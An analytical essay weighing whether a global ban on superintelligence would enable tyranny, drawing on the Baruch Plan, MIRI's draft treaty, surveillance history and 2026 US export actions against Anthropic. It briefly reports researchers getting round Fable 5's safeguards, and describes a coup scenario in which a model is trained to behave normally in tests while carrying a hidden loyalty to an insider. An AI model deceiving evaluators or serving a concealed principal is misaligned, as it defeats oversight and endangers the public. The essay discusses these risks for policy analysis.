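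The danger from an international agency depends on what it owns. A would-be tyrant would gain little by taking over the IAEA, which inspects reactors but does not own them. An agency that owned most of the world's AI chips would be a far more tempting target.

Bostrom thinks a single superpower could in theory be enough, but it would have to be extraordinarily dominant. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet Secretary of State James Byrnes found that they did not help him negotiate with the Soviet Union. A country might become dominant enough by building superintelligence first, but the ban is meant to prevent anyone from building it.

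### The plan for international ownership of atomic energy

The American government once proposed giving an international agency far more power than the IAEA has, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, completed a plan for controlling atomic energy. Its expert consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had concluded that inspections alone would not be enough.

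The consultants proposed a UN Atomic Development Authority that would own and operate all uranium mines, all refineries and all plants producing bomb material. It would also have its own reactors and research centers, where it would study both military and peaceful uses of atomic energy. Countries could run power plants under its license, using fuel that the consultants wrongly believed nobody could turn into weapons. The United States would transfer its bombs and factories to the authority in stages.

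The consultants also planned for the authority's collapse. They wanted to spread its plants among several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would gain a decisive lead if governments seized the plants on their own soil. This would have made the authority less useful to any one government that captured it, but it would also have let several countries start making bombs soon after a breakdown.

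The Acheson–Lilienthal report did not mention punishment, to avoid suggesting that the United States mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to *international control*, a history page from OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office. The financier Bernard Baruch added punishment to the American proposal, which he presented to the UN in June 1946. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no country would be able to veto it. He also left mining and refining to private companies, so the international authority would have owned less than Acheson and Lilienthal proposed.

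Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons under which countries would destroy their bombs within three months. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, Moscow rejected international inspection and control, the authority's right to impose sanctions, and the loss of its veto.

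The order of the steps in Baruch's plan was also unfair to the Soviet Union, which would have had to start by letting outsiders survey its resources while the United States kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have backed out partway through, having given up very little. Stalin was close to having his own bomb and, according to Carnegie Endowment (2005), was unwilling to accept any plan that limited Soviet sovereignty. The Americans found Gromyko's plan just as unacceptable, because it required them to disarm early.

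The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, and the much weaker IAEA followed in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a powerful monopoly.

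Nobody ever created the authority, so the episode provides no evidence about whether it would have become tyrannical. It does show how strongly great powers resist such an authority, since the negotiations failed even though they began less than a year after Hiroshima, when fear of the bomb was intense. But the plan's ambition was not its only problem, because by mid-1946 the American government had given up on international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes, and the Soviet government was also interested mainly in publicity and information.

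Governments don't seem keen on a strong agency for AI either. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) found no political appetite for an agency even as elaborate as the IAEA, and noted that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention an AI agency.

### Two governments in charge

Scher and colleagues would give most of the power to governments. Their draft treaty would create an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. The council would set policy, pay for the treaty's technical body and appoint its director-general. It could act only by consensus, and either member could veto any decision by the technical body.

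The drafters modeled this council on the IAEA's board, but that board has 35 members. Under the draft, other countries could join the council's discussions only by invitation. They could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them. Any amendment that the United States and China agreed on would take effect without anyone else's approval. The drafters expect that other powerful countries might join the council later, but they leave that to negotiation.

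Taiwan could be an awkward case because China claims it as its territory. The drafters suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the treaty and admit inspectors, as it does for nuclear safeguards. Taiwan would then have no vote on the rules for its own chip industry, while China could veto them.

The consensus rule would prevent the United States and China from using the council against each other, but it would also let either country block council action against itself, such as a challenge inspection, which both governments would have to approve. To catch each other cheating, they would have to rely on routine inspections and their own intelligence agencies. The arrangement would therefore work much like an arms-control treaty between the two superpowers, but for other countries it would be closer to rule by two foreign governments on this one subject.

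*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux's argument that rivals are unlikely to see a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. The proposal by Scher and colleagues avoids some of the Baruch Plan's mistakes in its treatment of China. They describe a gradual path on which the American and Chinese governments would disclose the same information, such as the locations of their data centers, before accepting binding limits. They also say the United States would give up its lead. India and Brazil would have more reason to complain, because the ban could keep them behind both superpowers for decades.

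### From sanctions to military force

Under MIRI's draft, a government accused of breaking the rules would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centers. Except in emergencies, governments would first have to try other measures, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

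The draft also requires an attacker to act in proportion to the threat, announce its targets and the conditions for ending the attack, and avoid harming civilians where practical. The attacker could not annex territory or use the attack to change a country's government.

But a member could attack without asking the council first if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. The council would review the attack afterward. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. The other members would have promised not to retaliate against an attack that met the treaty's conditions.

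These powers would also apply to countries that never joined, although treaties normally bind only the states that accept them. Outsiders would need supervision to own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence, and members could attack them for trying to build it. The draft bases this on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to armed attacks, and lawyers have long disputed whether it permits striking first.

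Critics see enforcing a treaty against a country that never joined it as domination, because that country would have to obey rules it had no vote on or risk being bombed. Advocates can answer that a government building superintelligence would also be endangering everyone else without their consent. That is a serious argument if the danger is as great as they believe. But the attacker would decide whether the evidence was good enough, and governments have badly misjudged other countries' weapons before, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

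The drafters cite several precedents, including the 1998 bombing of Iraq, the June 2025 strikes on Iran, and Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy many Iranian centrifuges. These show that countries can use force against weapons programs without a world government. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Attacking a data center in Russia could start a nuclear war, so a threat to attack one would be much less believable. The treaty's harshest measures would therefore fall mainly on weaker countries, while some of the countries most able to defy it would be fairly safe.

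### Whether governments would comply willingly

Advocates hope that force would rarely be necessary. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no government would build superintelligence if it understood that doing so would kill its own people. North Korea, for example, defied international law to build nuclear weapons but has never used them against its enemies. If a few leaders remained unconvinced, a coalition of major powers could warn them that it would treat any attempt as a threat to its survival.

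The North Korean example supports only half of this argument. North Korea avoided a suicidal war, but it still built the weapons that other countries tried to keep from it. Yudkowsky and Soares think building superintelligence is itself suicidal, so a leader would have to share that view to be deterred from building it as North Korea was deterred from war.

They acknowledge that a reckless government might go ahead if it expected a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, though they think the real odds are far worse. But Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, and a leader who accepted that figure might well be tempted to go ahead. The argument from self-interest is therefore strongest if leaders come to believe the risk is much higher than many experts estimate.

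Even governments that accepted the lower figure might cooperate, depending on why they wanted to race. A government that was racing only because it feared a rival would win might be satisfied if mutual inspection could show that the rival had stopped. A government that wanted superintelligence even if nobody else was building it would have to be bribed or coerced. Scher and colleagues would offer members security and access to AI hardware for permitted uses. If these incentives worked on nearly everyone, Hanson's world government would be unnecessary. If several strong countries still refused, the ban would need either much more coercive power than any institution has today or a lot of luck.

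### Safeguards and the right to leave

The draft's safeguards protect some countries better than others. Its technical body would have to share everything it learned with both the American and Chinese governments, so neither could easily use the body to spy on the other in secret. This sharing would not help a third country if both governments wanted to hold that country back.

Limiting the treaty to superintelligence would make it harder to abuse, but the draft would treat any unauthorized training above the legal limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. A university that ran an ordinary project on too many chips could therefore fall under the rules that permit force, although an attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate. The drafters also admit that their definition of AI may be too broad.

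In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could immediately lower the computing limits or widen the list of restricted research. The changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them. This is a valuable protection because anyone who wanted to keep the changes would have to make the case for them.

The ban would have no expiry date, and the United States and China would both have to agree to loosen it. Either could so keep it in force after the danger had passed, perhaps because the restrictions hurt its rivals more. A country that objected would have no remedy except to leave.

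Leaving the treaty would be difficult. A country would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment before it left. Members could still attack it afterward if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. A small country would therefore remain subject to the ban in practice even after leaving. The United States or China would have a better chance of keeping its chips, since few others could force it to give them up.

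Scher and colleagues list ways to make leaving the agreement even harder. The two superpowers could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's data centers, or require chips to have continuing approval from several governments. They could also keep important hardware in third countries, which could confiscate it. These measures would make a sudden race less likely, but would also let foreign governments cripple a country's AI industry over an unrelated dispute.

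Making the treaty easy to leave would discourage governments from misusing it, because other members would start to withdraw. It would also let a country with large data centers prepare in secret, withdraw and begin a forbidden training run before anyone could respond. Governments could instead make the treaty expire every ten years unless they renewed it. Neither superpower could then prolong the ban alone, but each renewal would give governments a legal opportunity to start racing to build superintelligent AI.

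## Whether narrow monitoring powers stay narrow

The objection's fourth premise is that whoever held the power to enforce a ban would abuse it, or that the power would become permanent. Few democracies have turned into tyrannies because of one surveillance law, so most of the useful evidence concerns a milder problem, mission creep, in which a government obtains a power for one purpose, then uses it for others or keeps it after the original purpose has gone.

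### How powers spread

A tool that works against one kind of wrongdoing usually works against others. In 2008 the council in Poole, England, secretly watched a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a popular school's catchment area. It used a surveillance law that most people associated with terrorism and serious crime, and a tribunal later ruled that the surveillance was unlawful. A register of who rents AI chips would similarly interest tax inspectors and spies. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* points out that controls on access to AI could also protect domestic industries or give a government leverage in a diplomatic dispute.

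Organizations also look for new work when the old work runs out. The American charity now called the March of Dimes was founded to fight polio and turned to birth defects in 1958, after vaccines had largely solved its original problem. Few people objected, because it was a charity. An AI inspectorate with thousands of trained staff would have the same incentive to find more kinds of computing to inspect, and its staff might sincerely believe the new inspections were necessary.

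Emergencies make it easier for governments to obtain new powers. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and only one senator voted against it. If an AI system killed many people, governments could similarly find it easier to expand a ban's monitoring powers beyond their original limits.

Finally, it may be unclear when the danger from superintelligence is over, because nobody can name the event that would end it. Wars end on a known date, yet Britain kept rationing food until 1954, nine years after the Second World War.

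### Barnett's argument that a pause could become indefinite

This last problem is the main subject of Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed end date. They might pass an indefinite ban, as many have done with human cloning, or extend a temporary one. They might also regulate so strictly that development stopped in practice, as he thought had roughly happened with new nuclear plants in the United States.

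Barnett expected a temporary pause to continue by default, because he knew of no method that could prove a new AI system safe. Many people worry that an AI might hide its intentions even from close examination. If a law required developers to prove that an AI wasn't doing this, he doubted they could do so within decades. A longer pause would also be more frightening to end, because chips would keep piling up and capabilities might jump almost overnight once developers could use them all. People who wanted a ban for other reasons, such as fear for their jobs, would lobby to keep it.

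Barnett's main example was Germany, where a three-month moratorium on older nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident grew into a complete phaseout. A temporary measure did become permanent, but Germans chose that outcome openly. An earlier government had already agreed to phase out nuclear power, and parliament approved the new phaseout by 513 to 79. Barnett also listed moratoriums that governments or scientists soon lifted, including the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA and the 2014 one on research that makes viruses more dangerous. He also cited the pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958, but it collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before a treaty banned tests above ground.

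The DNA moratorium ended partly because biologists could do cautious experiments and learn that the danger was smaller than they had feared. A ban on superintelligence would rule out the most informative experiments. Legislators could accept less than proof of safety, as aviation regulators do when they require a catastrophic failure to be extremely improbable, but those regulators rely on decades of flights, and the first superintelligence would have no such record. So Barnett is probably right that a ban would be hard to end, and some advocates would agree, since MIRI's draft treaty has no expiry date.

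Bans on human cloning have lasted for decades without anyone monitoring the public, so a long ban does not have to involve much surveillance. Barnett thought AI would be different because it keeps getting cheaper to build. Maintaining a pause for more than a few decades, he argued, could plausibly require a global police state, though he admitted this was uncertain. He also warned that the distrust such a state created could outlast it, just as communist rule still affects how eastern Germans vote.

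### The plutonium economy

In the 1970s, people made a very similar prediction about nuclear power. Many governments were planning to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel and burn it in new reactors, including fast breeders, which can produce more plutonium than they consume. About eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb, and a "plutonium economy" would have meant transporting many tonnes of it every year.

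In "Policing Plutonium", a 1975 article in a Harvard law journal, Russell Ayres expected the authorities to investigate the private lives of nuclear workers and to spy on political groups that might try to steal plutonium. He thought the pressure to search whole neighborhoods without warrants after a theft would be overwhelming, and that judges might well allow such searches.

A British royal commission under the physicist Brian Flowers reached a similar conclusion in 1976. It expected informers, wiretaps and the opening of mail to be used against extremists and foreign agents. It worried more that surveillance would grow gradually along with the stock of plutonium, until one serious incident made the public accept measures it would once have rejected. By then the country would depend too heavily on plutonium to give it up. The commission advised against relying on plutonium unless there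 was no reasonable alternative. The Austrian writer Robert Jungk went further the following year in *The Nuclear State*, arguing that nuclear power would make society as a whole more authoritarian.

Efforts to protect nuclear material have led to wider police powers and closer monitoring of workers in some countries. In 1976 Parliament gave the constables who guarded British nuclear sites wider powers to carry guns and to pursue stolen material. The national force that succeeded them has jurisdiction up to five kilometers beyond the fences. American nuclear workers undergo criminal-record checks, psychological assessments and random drug tests. In West Germany, the domestic intelligence service bugged the home of Klaus Traube, a manager at a company building a fast breeder reactor, because it wrongly suspected him of helping terrorists. He had lost his job by the time *Der Spiegel* exposed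 the operation in 1977.

Yet none of these countries became a police state, and most people in them never noticed the security measures. Critics of the ban could object that the prediction was never fairly tested, because plutonium use grew far less than planned. British planners had discussed 104 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2000, about a third of it from fast breeders. Britain had about 12 gigawatts that year and no working fast breeder. President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial plutonium recycling in the United States in 1977, and West Germany never started up its large breeder. Britain separated about 140 tonnes of plutonium, but most of it has stayed at one heavily guarded site.

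France is a better test. It separates about ten tonnes of plutonium a year and carries it by road across the country to a fuel factory. It has remained a democracy with a noisy antinuclear movement. But in 2003, after Greenpeace activists stopped a plutonium truck, the government made information about such shipments a defense secret. The French record counts against Jungk's broad claim. It is weaker evidence against Ayres and Flowers, because they worried most about what would follow a major theft, and France has not had one.

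Ayres and Flowers expected wide use of a dangerous material to lead to surveillance, so they saw forgoing the technology as a way to protect liberty, whereas critics of an AI ban expect the ban itself to lead to surveillance. In both cases, the amount of policing would depend on how many people could get hold of the dangerous material or technology.

### American telephone records

The American program to collect telephone records had a better chance to grow because it was secret. In October 2001 President Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to gather records of Americans' calls in bulk without a court order. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. In May 2006 the government moved the program under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant to" an authorized investigation. The government argued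 that nearly everyone's records were relevant because a terrorist's calls might be among them, and a secret court agreed.

In March 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. He answered no. That June, *The Guardian* published one of the court's orders, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked.

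In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded by three votes to two that Section 215 did not authorize the program and that the government should end it. Among other things, the law required records to be relevant to a particular investigation and allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to collect them. The board found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The two dissenters thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable and the program might still prove useful.

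The board also explained that analysts could start with one suspect and search that person's contacts, those people's contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each person had 75 new contacts, one search would reach more than 420,000 telephone numbers. The board saw no sign that officials had deliberately misused the records, for example to spy on political opponents, so the program is a poor example of tyranny. But it is a clear case of a power expanding far beyond what the law seemed to allow.

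In June 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records through the USA Freedom Act. Telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a judge's approval to request records connected to a specific suspect. It still received 534 million records in 2017, including duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets. After technical problems led it to delete three years of records, the NSA stopped using the system in early 2019. The legal authority expired in March 2020.

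The power ended after lasting nearly two decades in one form or another. Critics can reasonably stress how long that took and that the reform depended on a leak. Advocates can point out that a democracy did take the power back, even though the threat of terrorism never officially ended.

### The order that shut down Anthropic's models

Governments can also gain power over AI without a ban, as the United States did in 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which the company considered better than nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a few trusted partners. Fable 5 had safeguards to block such uses and was open to the public.

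Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would need a license "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

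The two sides disagree about whether the order was justified. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers got around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says less capable models could do the same in its tests. The administration held that the company had not taken the concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the government based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported.

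Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recalled that in February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Anthropic had refused contract terms allowing any lawful use because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. That history makes the suspicion understandable but doesn't prove it. OpenAI, which had no such dispute, also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request that month, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

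Lutnick based the order on a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to every foreigner in the world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives the model itself. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether the department had skipped a required notice process, what criteria it would use to lift the order, and who would decide.

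On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos again, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. He lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, but the government kept continuing influence over what Anthropic releases. In return for the lifting, Sobhan reported, Anthropic agreed to cooperate with the government on protocols for these two models and future ones. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

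It also put pressure on companies to follow a voluntary policy. Earlier that month, the president had created a framework under which companies could choose to show the government their models before release. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the framework, S&P Global reported. He added that letters like Lutnick's did not need the interagency review that license applications get.

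In November the same bureau extended its chip controls to renting out computing power, which it had previously advised was not an export. Its new rule requires licenses for data centers abroad that provide large amounts of computing power from American chips to Chinese companies, among others. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access and issued the rule without one. The purpose stayed the same, but the power grew because Chinese companies could rent chips they weren't allowed to buy. A ban on superintelligence would create many such loopholes, and officials would have good reasons to close each one.

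Both sides can cite these cases. Critics can argue that if officials stretched a law about military intelligence to cover a chatbot, they would stretch a ban too. Advocates can answer that rejecting a ban did not prevent any of this, and that a statute with clear criteria might have restrained Lutnick. Anthropic itself wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. But a ban would restrain officials only if legislators also limited the older powers, because officials could otherwise use whichever law had fewer safeguards.

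### How well safeguards have worked

Sunset clauses, which make a power expire unless legislators renew it, have a mixed record. Section 215 was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended it repeatedly, and many members who voted to do so didn't know about the bulk collection. Once they knew, the next deadline forced them to negotiate the 2015 reform, and the authority expired at the 2020 deadline. Deadlines achieve much less where renewal is routine. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and for more than four decades presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

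Independent courts did badly while they worked in secret. The surveillance court heard only from the government and did not write a full opinion explaining why bulk collection was legal until 2013, seven years after first approving it. It did discipline the NSA in 2009, after learning that only 1,935 of the 17,835 phone numbers on an alert list met its standard of suspicion. An ordinary appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the program was illegal, but nobody could have brought that case effectively without the leak. The 2015 reform let outside lawyers argue before the secret court, and any court supervising AI inspections could do the same. Courts can also be too slow. War on the Rocks reports that an Anthropic customer filed the first lawsuit against the export order on 23 June, only a week before Lutnick lifted it.

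Transparency reports are useful only if they show the scale of the monitoring. The Justice Department told Congress that it had made 212 applications for business records in 2012. Readers could not have guessed from that figure that a few of the applications covered most Americans' calls. Later reports gave the number of records as well as the number of targets, which is how the public learned of the 534 million records. Under an AI ban, a report on the number of inspections would reveal little unless it also gave the number of people whose files or prompts inspectors had read.

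Restricting the purpose of searches worked fairly well for the telephone records, which NSA analysts were allowed to search only for counterterrorism. It worked less well for a separate program that collects foreigners' messages. A court opinion released in 2023 described improper FBI searches of that data, including searches for people at racial-justice protests and donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI had wider access to the messages and more reasons to look for information about Americans. An AI inspectorate would therefore be safer if it kept its records away from the police and tax authorities and deleted them after checking them. Bostrom's proposal that several independent parties approve each use of a surveillance system would add protection if those parties were willing to refuse.

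Legislators could also keep the ban in force indefinitely but have the most intrusive monitoring powers, such as screening what people ask AI models, expire every two years unless they voted to renew them. If they let one of these powers lapse, inspectors would still have the chip registers and site visits, though they would miss more violations. This arrangement would answer part of Barnett's worry, because people could agree to reduce surveillance without first agreeing that superintelligence was safe. It would do little in a one-party state, where the legislature would renew whatever the government asked for.

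## Whether unrestricted AI development would concentrate power more

Critics of a ban usually compare it with the present world, in which many governments and companies hold power and none can control everyone. Advocates answer that keeping the present world is not an option, because AI will change how power is distributed if companies keep building more powerful systems. They argue that anyone who fears tyranny therefore has to compare the ban with the future that unrestricted development would bring.

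Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse parts of their treaty, including tracking researchers and gathering AI chips into monitored sites. But without a treaty, they expect a private company, possibly with government partners, to build superintelligence with very little public oversight. If the system did what its makers wanted, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control it, and there might be no way to take that control from them.

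They don't explain how they arrived at ten people, and today's AI executives are less free than the figure suggests. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff had leverage because the company was worth little without them. AI that could do their research would remove that leverage, so the figure is more believable for a company that has automated its research.

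The argument also assumes a superintelligence that obeys people, which MIRI thinks nobody knows how to build. It is therefore aimed at people more hopeful than MIRI, such as Nora Belrose, who thought researchers could learn to make AI behave as intended. If she is right, it matters a great deal whose intentions the AI follows. Otherwise, the AI itself may end up with the power, which *All Watched Over* (2026) also counts as concentration.

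### Rulers who no longer need people

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse to help. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out, which Yoon denied. The soldiers did not do it, and 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, which lasted about six hours. Armed robots that obeyed the president might have cleared the building before the vote.

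In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei thinks this dependence on people limits how repressive today's autocracies can be, because many people will refuse to do certain things. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, coordinated by AI, that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. For democracies, his main fear is that a handful of people could operate such a force without anyone else's cooperation.

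In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report from Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how this could happen. The most direct way is for a head of government or a general to replace staff with AI systems loyal to one person. In the South Korean case, that would have meant replacing the troops with such systems before giving the order.

It would be harder to detect a company insider who trained a model to behave normally in tests but serve the insider's interests when an opportunity came. If the company then used that model to help build its successors, the model could pass the hidden loyalty on to them. An army might eventually buy weapons run by one of these successors, and its generals would not know about the loyalty until the coup.

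Davidson and colleagues also describe a group that keeps the best AI to itself. The group would have far better help than anyone else with hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning, so it could gain power gradually and would need to use force only at the end, if at all.

They want AI companies to forbid such uses, check models for hidden loyalties and share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier, but they do not propose a ban. If these measures worked, unrestricted development would be much less dangerous to liberty than Scher and colleagues suppose. However, companies and officials would have to adopt them before AI was capable enough to be useful for seizing a country, and the measures are meant to restrain some of these same people.

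Citizens also have economic leverage, because most governments depend on taxes from people's work. If AI did most of the work, a government could get its revenue from data centers, as some now do from oil, and would lose less by treating its people badly. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, but it was already a stable democracy. *All Watched Over* adds that the most capable systems keep getting bigger and more expensive, so the few owners who can afford them might keep most of the wealth the systems create.

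### Reading what everyone says

Surveillance used to need many people too. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, plus informants, for a population of 16 million. At that ratio, the United States would need almost two million full-time employees.

AI could do most of the reading that mass surveillance requires. Amodei expects that a sufficiently powerful system could break into most computers, interpret the world's electronic messages, and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. It could detect disloyalty in a town before the residents organize. He also worries about propaganda from AI companions that learn about a person over years and slowly shape that person's opinions.

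American law might not prevent the first step. Amodei thinks the government could probably record conversations in public places on a huge scale without violating the Constitution. There was little point in doing so when no one could listen to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out most citizens' loyalties. He would support new legislation, or even a constitutional amendment, to stop this.

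### A lead that nobody can close

Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in one country around 2027 and working at many times human speed. If a single government commanded them and other countries had nothing similar, he doubts those countries could defend themselves.

Today's leading AI developers are not far ahead, but their lead might grow because each generation of AI can help build the next. Epoch AI measured a four-month lag between closed and downloadable models. If automated research made the leader's progress ten times faster, the leader would make more than three years of progress at the old speed in those four months. Followers would also speed up, but only once they had AI good enough to do the research.

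Nuclear weapons might still protect the countries that have them. Amodei isn't sure, because AI might find hidden submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. In a takeover by surveillance and propaganda, there might also never be a moment when launching missiles seemed justified. There is little evidence for these possibilities, and James Fearon expects that countermeasures would defeat submarine tracking.

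A balance between several AI powers would not necessarily protect anyone's freedom. Amodei compares one possible outcome to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with rival blocs that cannot conquer each other but can each repress their own people indefinitely. This is a serious problem for critics who think competition between states is enough to prevent tyranny.

China's government worries him most, because it combines advanced AI, autocracy and an existing surveillance system. He worries next about the democracies that lead in AI, then undemocratic countries that host large data centers, and then AI companies, including his own. He would deny China chips and help the United States and its allies get ahead, while keeping domestic mass surveillance and propaganda strictly off limits. His plan therefore relies on giving one group of countries the kind of lead he fears others gaining. He acknowledges this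 danger, comparing the democracies to an immune system that can turn against the body. Anthropic sells AI to American defense and intelligence agencies, so it has a commercial interest in part of the plan.

### Surveillance without a ban

Governments have been expanding AI surveillance quickly for reasons unrelated to any ban on superintelligence. Hong Kong's police added facial recognition to their street cameras on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network*. They had about 5,000 cameras and planned to have 60,000 by 2028. The police credit the cameras with more than 2,800 arrests since 2024, but those arrests came before the new software, so they are little evidence of what it adds. The police commissioner promised that the system "won't be abused". The Australian Strategic Policy Institute reported in 2025 that mainland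 China's government was already using AI to automate censorship and suppress dissent in advance.

American police use cameras that photograph passing license plates. Security researchers counted over 335,000 from one company, Flock Safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Police reportedly pulling motorists over*. Officers once used such cameras mainly to look for particular cars, but AI can now search everyone's journeys for drivers whose routes look suspicious. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported in October 2026 that police were stopping such drivers, sometimes using a minor traffic violation as a pretext and concealing the real reason. *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (Bondank, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, warns that the same network can track dissenters.

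In *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, Epstein (2026), who works for the ACLU of Massachusetts, describes federal agencies using companies such as Palantir to combine Americans' personal data, including precise locations, in enormous databases. The title overstates the case, since the Massachusetts Senate passed a strong privacy bill in response. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) imagines the FBI using hundreds of AI-run accounts to get into protesters' private chat groups, but argues that the technology for industrial-scale observation already exists and is widely used.

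A facial recognition search can cover many innocent people. In Britain, police in Hampshire and the Isle of Wight scanned 406,001 faces in a year and made 26 arrests during those operations, or one for every 15,600 faces, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. In January 2026, a search of stored images wrongly linked a software engineer, Alvi Choudhury, to a burglary, and police held him for nearly ten hours. But police forces also faced outside oversight. The High Court upheld the London police's policy in April, Essex Police suspended their scanning for a time over accuracy and bias, and the data regulator audited five forces and made 107 recommendations.

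Critics can't assume that a world without a ban would be free of mass surveillance, because police departments already conduct it with AI. The ban wouldn't cover the AI they use, so advocates can't claim that it would end this surveillance.

### Many developers and open models

The critics' most hopeful answer is that unrestricted development might spread power. If dozens of companies build advanced AI and some let anyone download it, citizens and small countries can defend themselves with the same tools that rulers use. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that an institution that controls access to the best AI starts to think of itself as the technology's governor. His example is a policy that let Anthropic secretly make its AI less helpful to users who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers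 complained. This episode supports Konwinski, because customers and researchers have more influence over a company when they can go elsewhere.

Competition can also make it harder for AI companies to check governments by refusing to help them. Anthropic refused to let federal agencies use its models for domestic mass surveillance, but its refusal could stop the surveillance only if no capable rival was willing to help. A government that can choose from dozens of suppliers is more likely to find one that will.

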